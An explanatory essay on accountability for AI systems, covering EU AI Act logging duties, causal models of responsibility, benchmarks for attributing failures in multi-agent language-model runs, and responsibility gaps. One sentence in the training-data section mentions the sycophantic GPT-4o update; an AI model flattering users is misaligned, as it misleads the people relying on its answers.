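The European Union's AI Act requires records for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI that assesses people's credit. The "provider" develops the system or has it developed, and the "deployer" uses it, so a bank that builds and uses its own mortgage model is both.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life |
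| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them |

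In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended *Article 113*, the parts of the Act that contain Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Machinery, which may include some care robots, now has a separate route. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must add corresponding duties to the machinery rules, also by August 2028.

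Articles 72 and 73 were not postponed, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the provisions that define "high-risk" were postponed. A lender can therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor or report on until December 2027. That seems the more natural reading, though a court may have to decide.

Article 12 states what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and supporting later monitoring, but it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A bank's logs could therefore comply with Article 12 but omit the approver's name, making it impossible to tell whether the bank followed its own rule. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a mortgage, but the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and banks must keep these logs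 as part of the records that financial law already demands.

Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities of a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for learning-based systems because retraining a faulty model and discarding the old weights could prevent investigators from establishing what went wrong.

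Technical standards should supply the missing detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. It also reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management, so providers still have none on what to log.

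### Recorders in automated vehicles

United Nations rules for vehicles are narrower and more exact. UN Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders, which store quantities such as speed and braking for the few seconds around a crash. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires a second recorder. It logs the time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre, and whenever the driver overrides it.

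The second rule is designed for a dispute in which the driver blames the car and the manufacturer blames the driver, so its required fields could show whether the driver or the car was in control. Those fields would not explain why the car failed to recognise a pedestrian. An investigator would need the camera images and the outputs of the trained model that interpreted them. The AI Act covers far more kinds of system, but it leaves each provider to work out which disputes its records may need to settle.

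### Privacy and cost

A full record of what a machine did also captures the people near it. Rose's black box would contain images and sound from her home, including the cleaner and the neighbour who found her. The bank's log has a similar problem, because comparing approval rates between ethnic groups requires knowing or estimating each applicant's ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus addresses part of this by letting deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

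The bank can keep personal details in a separate encrypted store and put only their fingerprints in the chained log, so that it can delete the details when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. It has to add a random number to each detail before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could try "group A" and "group B" and see which one matches. Nian and colleagues recommend measures such as redaction and encryption, but say they have not established which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. Once the bank deletes the details, no one can determine whether a rule that depends on them was met, so the retention period should be at least as long as the period in which people can complain.

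The cost of logging depends mainly on what the system does. If the record of one mortgage decision takes 10 kilobytes, 40,000 decisions take 400 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. A robot that keeps video can fill that space in minutes. Paying people to design the log, answer requests and review incidents costs more than storage. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. The EU concedes in the Omnibus that the burden has been heavier than expected, but it blames late standards and late national arrangements. If Raposo is right, the burden will return in December 2027. However, she is criticizing the Act as a whole, and logging is probably one of the cheaper duties for a system that already processes everything digitally.

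### Who holds the record

Winfield and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that after an accident like Rose's, her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong. The party with the most to lose often designs the log, stores it and decides who may read it. Sending daily fingerprints of the log to a regulator would prevent later rewriting, but only law or contract can oblige the manufacturer to record enough and to open the log to the family.

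Often no single party has the whole record. The AI Act only requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control. If the bank rents a model from a vendor, the bank may hold the applications and scores while the vendor knows which version of the model was running. The bank should settle in the contract what the vendor will log, how long it will keep the logs and when it will hand them over. Such terms are harder to settle when agents from different companies deal with one another, and there may be no contract if the agents meet on the open internet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that dealings between companies' agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

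The flight recorder is also an awkward model for accountability. Air accident investigators want to prevent future crashes, and Winfield and colleagues explain that the information investigators collect may not be used to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. People speak more openly as a result. If a black box is meant to establish who is responsible for a harm, its contents will end up before courts and regulators, and manufacturers will have a reason to record less. Requiring them to record the important fields would remove most of that incentive. Nobody can compel candour in interviews, so there is a good case for giving what staff tell safety investigators the same protection it has in aviation.

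A company can also keep records for show, logging every approval while its employees approve hundreds of actions an hour without reading them. Its log will look better than that of a company whose employees sometimes forget to click. Recording what the approver saw and for how long would make this easier to detect, but rehearsing an investigation would be a stronger test. Winfield and colleagues planned three staged accidents with real robots, in which volunteers play the victims, witnesses and investigators. A bank could similarly ask an outsider to pick twenty old refusals and try to establish, from the records alone, which version of the model decided each one and who, if anyone, reviewed it in time. If the outsider could not answer a question, the bank could add the missing field before a real complaint arrived.

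## Tracing a failure to its causes

A complete log can show that two things went wrong without showing which of them caused the harm. Suppose the outsider who rehearses an investigation at the bank picks an old refusal with a complete log. It shows that a clerk typed the applicant's income too low and that, in the same week, a manager raised the cut-off without the approval the bank's rules require. The outsider still has to work out whether the clerk's error, the manager's change or both caused the refusal. Philosophers call this a question of actual causation, which concerns what caused this refusal rather than what tends to cause refusals in general.

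### A causal model of one refusal

The usual tool is a structural causal model, which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes as a set of variables and a set of equations that determine their values. Four variables are enough for the refusal:

- E is 1 if the clerk entered the wrong income and 0 otherwise.
- M is 1 if the manager raised the cut-off and 0 otherwise.
- S is the applicant's score, and S = 640 − 40E.
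- R is 1 if the bank refuses her. This happens when S is below the cut-off, which is 620 + 40M.

Factors that the causal model does not explain, such as why the clerk was careless or what the manager was thinking, are its exogenous variables. E, M, S and R are its endogenous variables. Each equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a programming language. Lowering S can change R, but if an officer overrules the model and sets R to 0, S does not change. To find out what would have happened with the right income, the investigator sets E to 0, leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates.

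Which causes an analysis can find depends on which variables its model includes. Halpern points out that a model with no variable for smoking can never identify smoking as a cause of someone's lung cancer. He considers this an advantage, because it makes people argue about which model describes the world best, as lawyers already do. This dependence on the model also gives each side in a dispute a reason to leave out variables that would count against it.

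### When each fault would have been enough

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails here because the bank would have refused the applicant even if either fault alone had been corrected. She scored 600 against a cut-off of 660. The right income would have raised her score only to 640, and the old cut-off of 620 would still have been above her score of 600. By this test neither fault caused the refusal, so the clerk and the manager can each blame the other.

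Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting the investigator first set some of the other variables to chosen values, called a contingency. A fault is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency. If the investigator restores the old cut-off, the refusal depends on the clerk's entry, because 600 fails and 640 passes. The entry is therefore a cause. The manager's decision is also a cause, because the refusal depends on it when the income is set to the right figure.

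Two further conditions prevent this freedom from making everything a cause. First, if the fault is left in place, the contingency must not change the outcome, even when the investigator also resets the variables between the fault and the outcome to their actual values. Second, a cause must not include anything superfluous, so "the clerk mistyped the income and sneezed" does not qualify.

The first of these conditions matters when one fault takes effect before another can. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) describe two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a model that contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, both children count as causes. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle corrects this, because Billy's rock never hit it. A bank can have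 the same problem if it runs a fraud filter before the credit model and stops at the first refusal. If both contain a fault and the log does not show the order in which they ran, an investigator may blame the credit model for a refusal it did not cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

Causation in this sense is all or nothing, so Chockler and Halpern defined a degree of responsibility. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

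If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before one voter's choice became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

Either of the bank's two faults was enough to cause the failure by itself, so the outcome depends on one fault only after the other is changed, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Now suppose the faults were smaller, so that the wrong income lowered the applicant's score by 15 points and the manager raised the cut-off by 10.

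| | Large faults: score and cut-off | Result | Small faults: score and cut-off | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither fault | 640, 620 | Approved | 640, 620 | Approved |
| Clerk's fault only | 600, 620 | Refused | 625, 620 | Approved |
| Manager's fault only | 640, 660 | Refused | 640, 630 | Approved |
| Both faults | 600, 660 | Refused | 625, 630 | Refused |
| Degree for each fault | | 1/2 | | 1 |

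With small faults the refusal needed both, so correcting either would have prevented it and each has a degree of 1. The two degrees add up to 2 here, but to 1 in the other case. In the 6–5 election the degrees add up to 6. The degree is therefore not a share, and the bank could not use it to divide the compensation between two departments. The clerk's degree can also fall when the clerk's mistake is larger, because the manager's mistake has grown too. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also note that under American law the existence of a second wrongdoer often does not reduce the first one's responsibility, and the victim may be able to recover the whole loss from whichever of them can pay.

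Chockler and Halpern hoped to fix a related weakness with weights. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and propose weighting the loads so that the first person gets more. But the porch would have survived either load alone, so by their own definition each person's degree is 1, and the weights change nothing. Weights help only where each load would have been enough to collapse the porch. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

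The degree of responsibility can also depend on which contingencies the investigator allows. In the model that records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw has a degree of 1 if the investigator allows the contingency in which Billy throws and misses. If the investigator rules this out because Billy never misses, the degree drops to 1/2. An expert witness who quotes a degree of responsibility should therefore have to provide both the model and the list of permitted contingencies.

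Engineers have a more modest use for the method. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a tool in IBM's hardware-checking software that takes a trace on which a requirement failed and marks the signal values that caused the failure with red dots. Exact calculation took too long for interactive use, so the tool approximates the causes. It needs only the trace and the requirement, which would make it easy to attach to a run-time monitor. For the bank's payment rule, it could mark the second payment and the missing approval. It could not show why the software paid twice, because the model contains nothing about the software.

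### Degrees of blame

An investigator needs to know all the facts to calculate a person's degree of responsibility. People usually act without knowing them, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame. This is the person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

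In the version of the bank's case with small faults, raising the cut-off by ten points harms the applicant only if her record is wrong. If the manager thought that 1 record in 100 was wrong, the manager's degree of blame is 0.01. But if an audit on her desk since March had put the figure at 30 in 100, her degree of blame is 0.3 when judged by what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern's formula can be applied to either set of beliefs, and they leave it to lawyers to argue over which one counts. A dated record of what the manager had received would do more to settle that argument than the formula.

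Neither number measures moral fault. Both ignore the person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge.

### Deciding in advance what to log

Engineers can draw a causal model before they build a system, just as an investigator draws one after a failure. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, use such models to decide which events to log. At this stage, the models need only arrows showing which variables influence which, and the equations can be added later.

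In their main example, a pilot flies a drone in weather for which he has no permission, and it crashes. An investigator will want to know what effect the pilot had on the crash. If something else influenced both the pilot's decision and the crash, the log could mislead her, because the two would be linked even if neither caused the other. On a causal diagram, such an influence appears as a back-door path, a route between the two that starts with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. Their diagram has one back-door path, which runs from the pilot back to the weather, then through the legal visibility limit, the flight permission and the take-off to the crash. The weather and the permission both influence the visibility limit, and a variable with two arrows on the path pointing into it blocks the path as long as nobody selects cases by its value. They conclude that the log needs to record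 only the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash.

The procedure is sound, but its result depends on which arrows the diagram includes. This diagram has no arrow from the weather to the crash, which is strange because the crash happened in bad weather. If gusts can bring a drone down, the weather influences both the pilot and the crash, so the log has to include it. Even if the diagram is right and the four entries are enough to measure the pilot's effect on the crash, they are not enough to judge whether he broke the rule, because that depends on the weather and on his permission.

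The models are more convincing as a way to compare designs. In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) consider three ways to arrange the controls of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian. In the first, the safety driver can take over at any time. In the second, the driver's input goes through the software, which may override it. In the third, the driver cannot influence the car at all. The model of this third design has no arrow from the driver to the car's path, so the driver cannot have caused a crash, and the company cannot hold her accountable for one. Under the first design, if neither the software nor the driver reacts, both are causes of the collision because either could have prevented it. Kacianka and Pretschner remark that a manufacturer might prefer to keep a person at the controls because doing so makes its own accountability less clear.

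They treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. However, it is not always necessary, since an officer may have to answer for a harm purely because of her position.

They also suggest that a company may justify not logging skin colour if it can show that skin colour has no causal influence on a decision. Somebody can check this by reading the rules if they are hand-written, but nobody knows in advance which factors causally influence a trained model's decisions. The tax department in Umbrello and van de Poel's example could not have discovered that its network disadvantaged an ethnic minority without knowing the ethnicity of at least some taxpayers.

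### Causes in the data and the training

When the system is a trained model, the arrows continue backwards from the weights to the training data, to the objective (the quantity that training optimizes) and to choices such as the random seed. Suppose the bank's model approves a smaller share of good payers in group B than in group A, and an investigator suspects 2,000 old loans from a branch that charged group B higher interest. The counterfactual question is what the gap would have been without those loans. To answer it, she has to remove the loans and retrain the model, because they have already shaped the weights and changing an input to the same model would not undo their effect.

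A new random seed alone might move the gap by a few points, so she should train perhaps ten models with the loans and ten without, and compare the average gaps. A bank can afford this for a small scoring model, but for a large language model, each repetition could cost as much as the original training.

Influence functions are an older statistical shortcut for estimating how much a result would change if one data point were missing. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning. Later work by Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi found that the estimates are often poor for deep networks. An investigator could still use them to choose which records to remove, then retrain to confirm the effect.

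Training records can also share responsibility like voters in a landslide. Suppose 1,000 of the old loans show the same unfair pattern, and any 400 of them would have been enough for the model to learn it. A single loan becomes decisive only after 600 others are removed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/601. If the investigator instead uses one variable for the decision to include that branch's records, that decision has a degree of responsibility of 1. Both models are correct, but the second is more useful for accountability because somebody made the decision and can be asked to justify it.

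Several changes to training may also combine to cause a failure, as OpenAI believed they had in the sycophantic GPT-4o update. To find the degree of responsibility of each of four such changes, a company might have to train 16 versions of the model, one for each combination.

Randomness after training also makes failures harder to trace. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that when agents or their surroundings behave randomly, the data may not determine what would have happened in a particular run. Suppose a bank's agent approves half of all borderline applicants under its old prompt and half under its new one, and it refused a woman under the old prompt. A hidden coin toss might decide each case the same way under either prompt, so that she would have been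 refused under the new one as well. Or the new prompt might reverse the effect of the toss, so that she would have been approved. Both models predict approval rates of 50%, so further cases cannot show which is right. Running her application a hundred times under the new prompt would show how often applicants like her are approved, but not whether she would have been approved that day.

### Which agent failed, and at which step

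Companies increasingly give one task to several language-model agents, for example one that plans, one that searches the web and one that writes code. When the final answer is wrong, somebody has to read the transcript and find the step that caused the error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these systems, 126 came from software that assembles a team of agents for each question, and the other, Magentic-One, was designed by hand.

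One method looks for the decisive error, which is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, it selects the earliest. This is the but-for test with the added assumption that, once a step is corrected, the agents get the later steps right. Without that assumption, a failure with two independent mistakes, each enough to ruin the answer, would have no decisive error. But the assumption also means that the method names only the agent that went wrong first. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to know where to start repairs, but a forum would want both agents named.

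Three experts produced the labels by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have done, and nobody reran the systems to check. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels before discussing them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a later benchmark, also has annotators judge from the log instead of intervening, and describes this as the usual practice in the field.

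The best methods in 2025 identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the step responsible in only 14.2%. On the much longer runs from Magentic-One, the best step accuracy was below 9%.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced human judgement with experiments. For a failed run, a language model that has seen the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system runs again from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on until a correction leads to success. For a successful run, software corrupts a random step and keeps the run if it now fails. The researchers collected more than 2,000 labelled failures this way and used them to train a small model to find the decisive step. On Who&When, the small model beat much larger models of the time by up to 18 percentage points.

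Replaying a run is closer to a real counterfactual than reading a log, but it can misidentify the cause of a failure when agents behave randomly. The procedure attributes the failure to the first step whose correction is followed by success. If a system would succeed on 30% of second attempts anyway, the procedure will attribute at least 30% of its failures to the first step, whatever went wrong. Replaying each correction several times would reduce this problem but require more computation.

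General-purpose models have improved considerably since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on part of Who&When. The automatically assembled teams took 9 steps on average and Magentic-One took 29.

| Model | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
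| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Finding the agent is easier than finding the step because a transcript has few agents and many steps, and a model that picks the wrong step may still pick one by the right agent. The small differences mean little because the percentages imply that there were only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in finding the step on long runs is a single run.

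Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal workings of smaller open models. They trained a simple classifier to pick out the faulty step from Qwen 7B's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads the transcript. On short runs, the classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, while the model itself found it at most 14.3% of the time when asked. They conclude that the model encodes the answer but fails to express it. That may be part of the explanation, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the classifier, unlike the prompted model, had learned from labelled failures.

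In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a specialised program on the activations of a larger model. The program found the right step in 45.4% of the short runs and 33.3% of the long ones, compared with the 37.3% and 20.7% they quote for AgenTracer's model. These figures cover nearly the whole benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### What planted errors can show

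Who&When is small because expert labels are expensive. Its successor, Who&When Pro, appeared in July 2026 and uses deliberately planted errors as the source of its labels. According to *CatchBench* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs based on 26 existing benchmarks, with text, images and video, and each label gives the agent, the step and the type of error. On a held-out part of the text runs, ReCast found the right step 91.4% of the time.

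This does not mean that the problem is nearly solved. For Who&When Pro, ReCast trained on other runs from the same benchmark, but for the original Who&When it trained on a separate collection. Who&When Pro is also easier, since picking a step at random succeeds 25.7% of the time, compared with 16.4% on the original's short runs and 5.8% on its long runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model without special training, reached 63.6% on Who&When Pro when it read the transcript step by step, but 32.0% on the original's short runs and 19.0% on its long runs.

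Experimenters know where they planted an error, so they can check whether a tool finds it. If the tool misses it, there is little reason to trust the tool with errors nobody knows about. Planting errors also produces thousands of labels for far less than human annotation would cost.

The label can be wrong, however, because a system may fail for reasons unrelated to the planted error. Suppose a researcher plants an error in each of 1,000 runs. Half of the errors are serious enough to ruin the answer, and the system would have failed in 20% of the runs without any interference. Of the 500 runs with a harmless error, 100 fail anyway. The researcher labels all 600 failures with the planted step, and 100 of those labels are wrong.

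Planted errors can also differ from real ones. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) plants them at steps chosen uniformly at random, while the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. A planted error may also stand out, for instance because its style differs from the surrounding steps, and a program can then learn to spot it without following the reasoning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help to predict the labels. It also tested a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time and so cannot follow how an error spreads. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, this classifier tied with GPT-4.1. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones, so the overall ranking depended on the proportion of each.

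A planted error is one wrong action by one agent, but a natural failure can have two sufficient causes, or come from a check that nobody performed or a task that the user described badly. High scores on planted errors don't show whether a tool can handle such failures. *RecordRoute* (2026) sensibly uses planted failures to study the parts of its method and natural failures to test whether the method finds the right step.

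A tool that is right less than half the time on natural failures can reduce how much an investigator has to read, but it cannot settle what caused a failure. On one set of natural failures, ReCast's first choice was right in 35.7% of runs, and the right step was among its top five in 78.0%. An investigator could correct each of those five steps in turn and rerun the system twenty times from that point. The hundred reruns would give her evidence about causes that she could not get from reading the transcript, but they are possible only if the company saved the system's state before every step.

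## From causes to people who must answer

An investigator who has found the faulty step in an agent's run still has to find somebody to answer for it. The agent took the step, but nobody wrote the rule it followed, and the people who built and ran the agent may truthfully say they did not expect the step. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some harms of this kind. *Responsibility Gaps* describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel somebody should bear.

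### Matthias's argument

With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer's specification determines who answers for the results. It describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who relies on it has control and answers for what happens. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer answers. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

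Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a given situation.
3. So neither of them is responsible for what it does there, and nobody else had more control than they did.

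One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a child.

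Society already accepts some losses for which nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, the public bears the cost. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases common. He considers it unrealistic to give up the machines, so he concludes that society faces a responsibility gap.

### What makers and operators can foresee

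The premise about prediction is strongest for machines that learn in use. If a bank's model has fixed weights, the bank can at least test the version it will run. But even when a machine learns in use, its manufacturer can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing each instance. The lift's manufacturer cannot foresee that this executive will miss this meeting, but it can foresee that a lift learning by trial and error will sometimes leave people waiting, since Matthias himself calls errors unavoidable in such systems. It could therefore add a simple program that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the lift has learned.

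A limit on waiting times would restore much of the old arrangement. Unlike the manual for a simple device, a specification for a learning machine cannot list everything the machine will do, but it can state what the machine must never do. If somebody waits half an hour for the lift, the lift has violated its specification and the manufacturer must answer for it.

Putting a machine into service is also an act, and it is fully under human control. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that a trained commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable if it kills civilians. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without proper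 warnings, but he calls this "a different point". A court or regulator would hardly see it as different, because there is still a decision and a person who can explain it.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing something may go wrong does not make a person responsible when it does. A traveller who knows she might be mugged on holiday is not to blame if she takes due care and is mugged anyway. The comparison is poor, because the mugger is responsible and the traveller risked only herself, whereas a bank that releases a model puts its applicants at risk. The objection does hold for a bank that took due care, because knowing the general risk makes people blameworthy only if they did too little about it. Some harms will happen even when they did enough.

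### Answering without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), replies that a person can be responsible for a harm without having foreseen it or been at fault. He means answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and was obliged to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener relies on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show contempt for the parents. The driver owes them his account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if all he can say is that he did his best. Kiener argues that answerability best explains such cases, though he admits that this argument is not conclusive. Answerability differs from strict liability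 because a driver who shows that he took care escapes blame.

Kiener then imagines a self-driving car in fog. Carol's software speeds the car up when the fog seems to clear, and Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash, along with any testers, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed to it, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people are responsible. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility.

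He acknowledges that having many people who could answer is also a problem, because a forum cannot question everybody and picking out a few would be arbitrary. He proposes that somebody take responsibility by declaration, so that others can hold that person answerable without injustice. A bank could do this by naming, in its specification, the officer who will answer for the mortgage model. The officer would need the power to suspend the model and see its records. Without it, the officer would only be a scapegoat chosen in advance. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke make a similar complaint about schemes in which a senior person accepts liability for whatever a machine does.

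Kiener's condition about causation also leaves out people whom a forum should question. In another of his cases, Dan's settings make the car accelerate, but a fault in Carol's backup system would have done so if they had not. Under Kiener's condition, Carol owes the victim no answer because she caused nothing. But every other car with that backup system may have the same fault, so a safety investigator has more reason to question Carol than Dan.

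Kiener argues that once people reliably answer to one another, nobody needs to look for blame unless the inquiry finds fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value blame partly because the prospect of it gives people a reason to take care. Kiener has the better case where nobody was at fault, since blaming careful people gives them no reason to be more careful. But at the start of an inquiry nobody knows whether anyone was at fault, and "I did my best" is of little use to a victim who cannot check it.

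### Four gaps and what records do about them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that learning is only one of their causes. Large organisations had such gaps before they had AI, because so many people were involved.

A **culpability gap** exists when everyone involved in a wrong has a valid excuse. Records remove some of these excuses. A manager cannot plead ignorance of a limit in the specification, or of a breach that the monitor has already reported to her, but she can still plead ignorance about refusals made before the report. Records do not help much when many people each made a mistake too small to deserve blame.

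A **moral accountability gap** exists when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on opaque software may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient. The specification lets her explain what the software is for, and the trace shows which scan it examined and what it reported. Neither explains why the network classified the scan as cancer. She can still explain why she relied on the software, for instance because it had missed few cancers in tests and a second opinion would have taken a month.

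A **public accountability gap** arises when officials cannot explain a public body's decisions to citizens. Case officers used to exercise discretion in person, but automation moves much of it to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors in some American states who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that allocate welfare benefits. A published specification would let citizens contest the programmers' choices, and the trace can show whether the agency followed the specification. Citizens cannot use either one if the contractor owns both and refuses to disclose them.

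An **active responsibility gap** arises before any harm occurs, when the people who make or run a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. A manager may sincerely believe that her product benefits the public and that its effect on privacy is somebody else's concern. Having to write a specification with the people affected might change her mind, and a monitor would alert her to problems she would otherwise miss. But a team with a long list of satisfied requirements may stop looking for harms that the list omits. Legal liability cannot close this gap either, because a reckless company may cause no provable harm, or may be rich enough to pay damages.

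### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to address all four gaps through meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Engineers often say that a person controls a machine if it reliably responds to what she does. By that standard, a driver controls a car that lets her take the wheel, even if she has no time to do so. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt an account that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018, which sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

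The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the bank's reason for refusing a loan is that the applicant cannot repay it, a freelancer's healthy balance should count in her favour. A model that refuses her because her deposits are irregular does not track that reason. The bank can still satisfy the condition if loan officers notice and correct such cases, because "system" includes the people and the organisation. Even an unsupervised machine can satisfy it if the setting is simple enough, as when a self-driving car travels in a dedicated lane with signs it can read.

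Under the tracing condition, each relevant action of the system must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design, development or use who understands what the system can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it, and must be able to fulfill that role. The condition fails, for example, if managers understand the risks but have no motive to prevent accidents, while drivers have the motive but lack the skill.

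Records make both conditions easier to test. The specification lists the bank's reasons, and the trace shows whether decisions change when those reasons apply. To test tracing, the bank could insert ten plainly wrong refusals into an officer's queue and count how many she catches. If she catches only two, she does not control the model, even though her name is on the form.

The word "relevant" in the tracking condition does not settle whose reasons should prevail. Shareholders have reasons to want profitable lending, and applicants have reasons to want equal treatment. Meaningful human control is also a goal for designers, so it does not by itself identify who must answer for a system that never achieved it. The best candidate is whoever approved the system even though nobody met the tracing condition, and the bank's records should show who that was.

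### When the nearest operator absorbs the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

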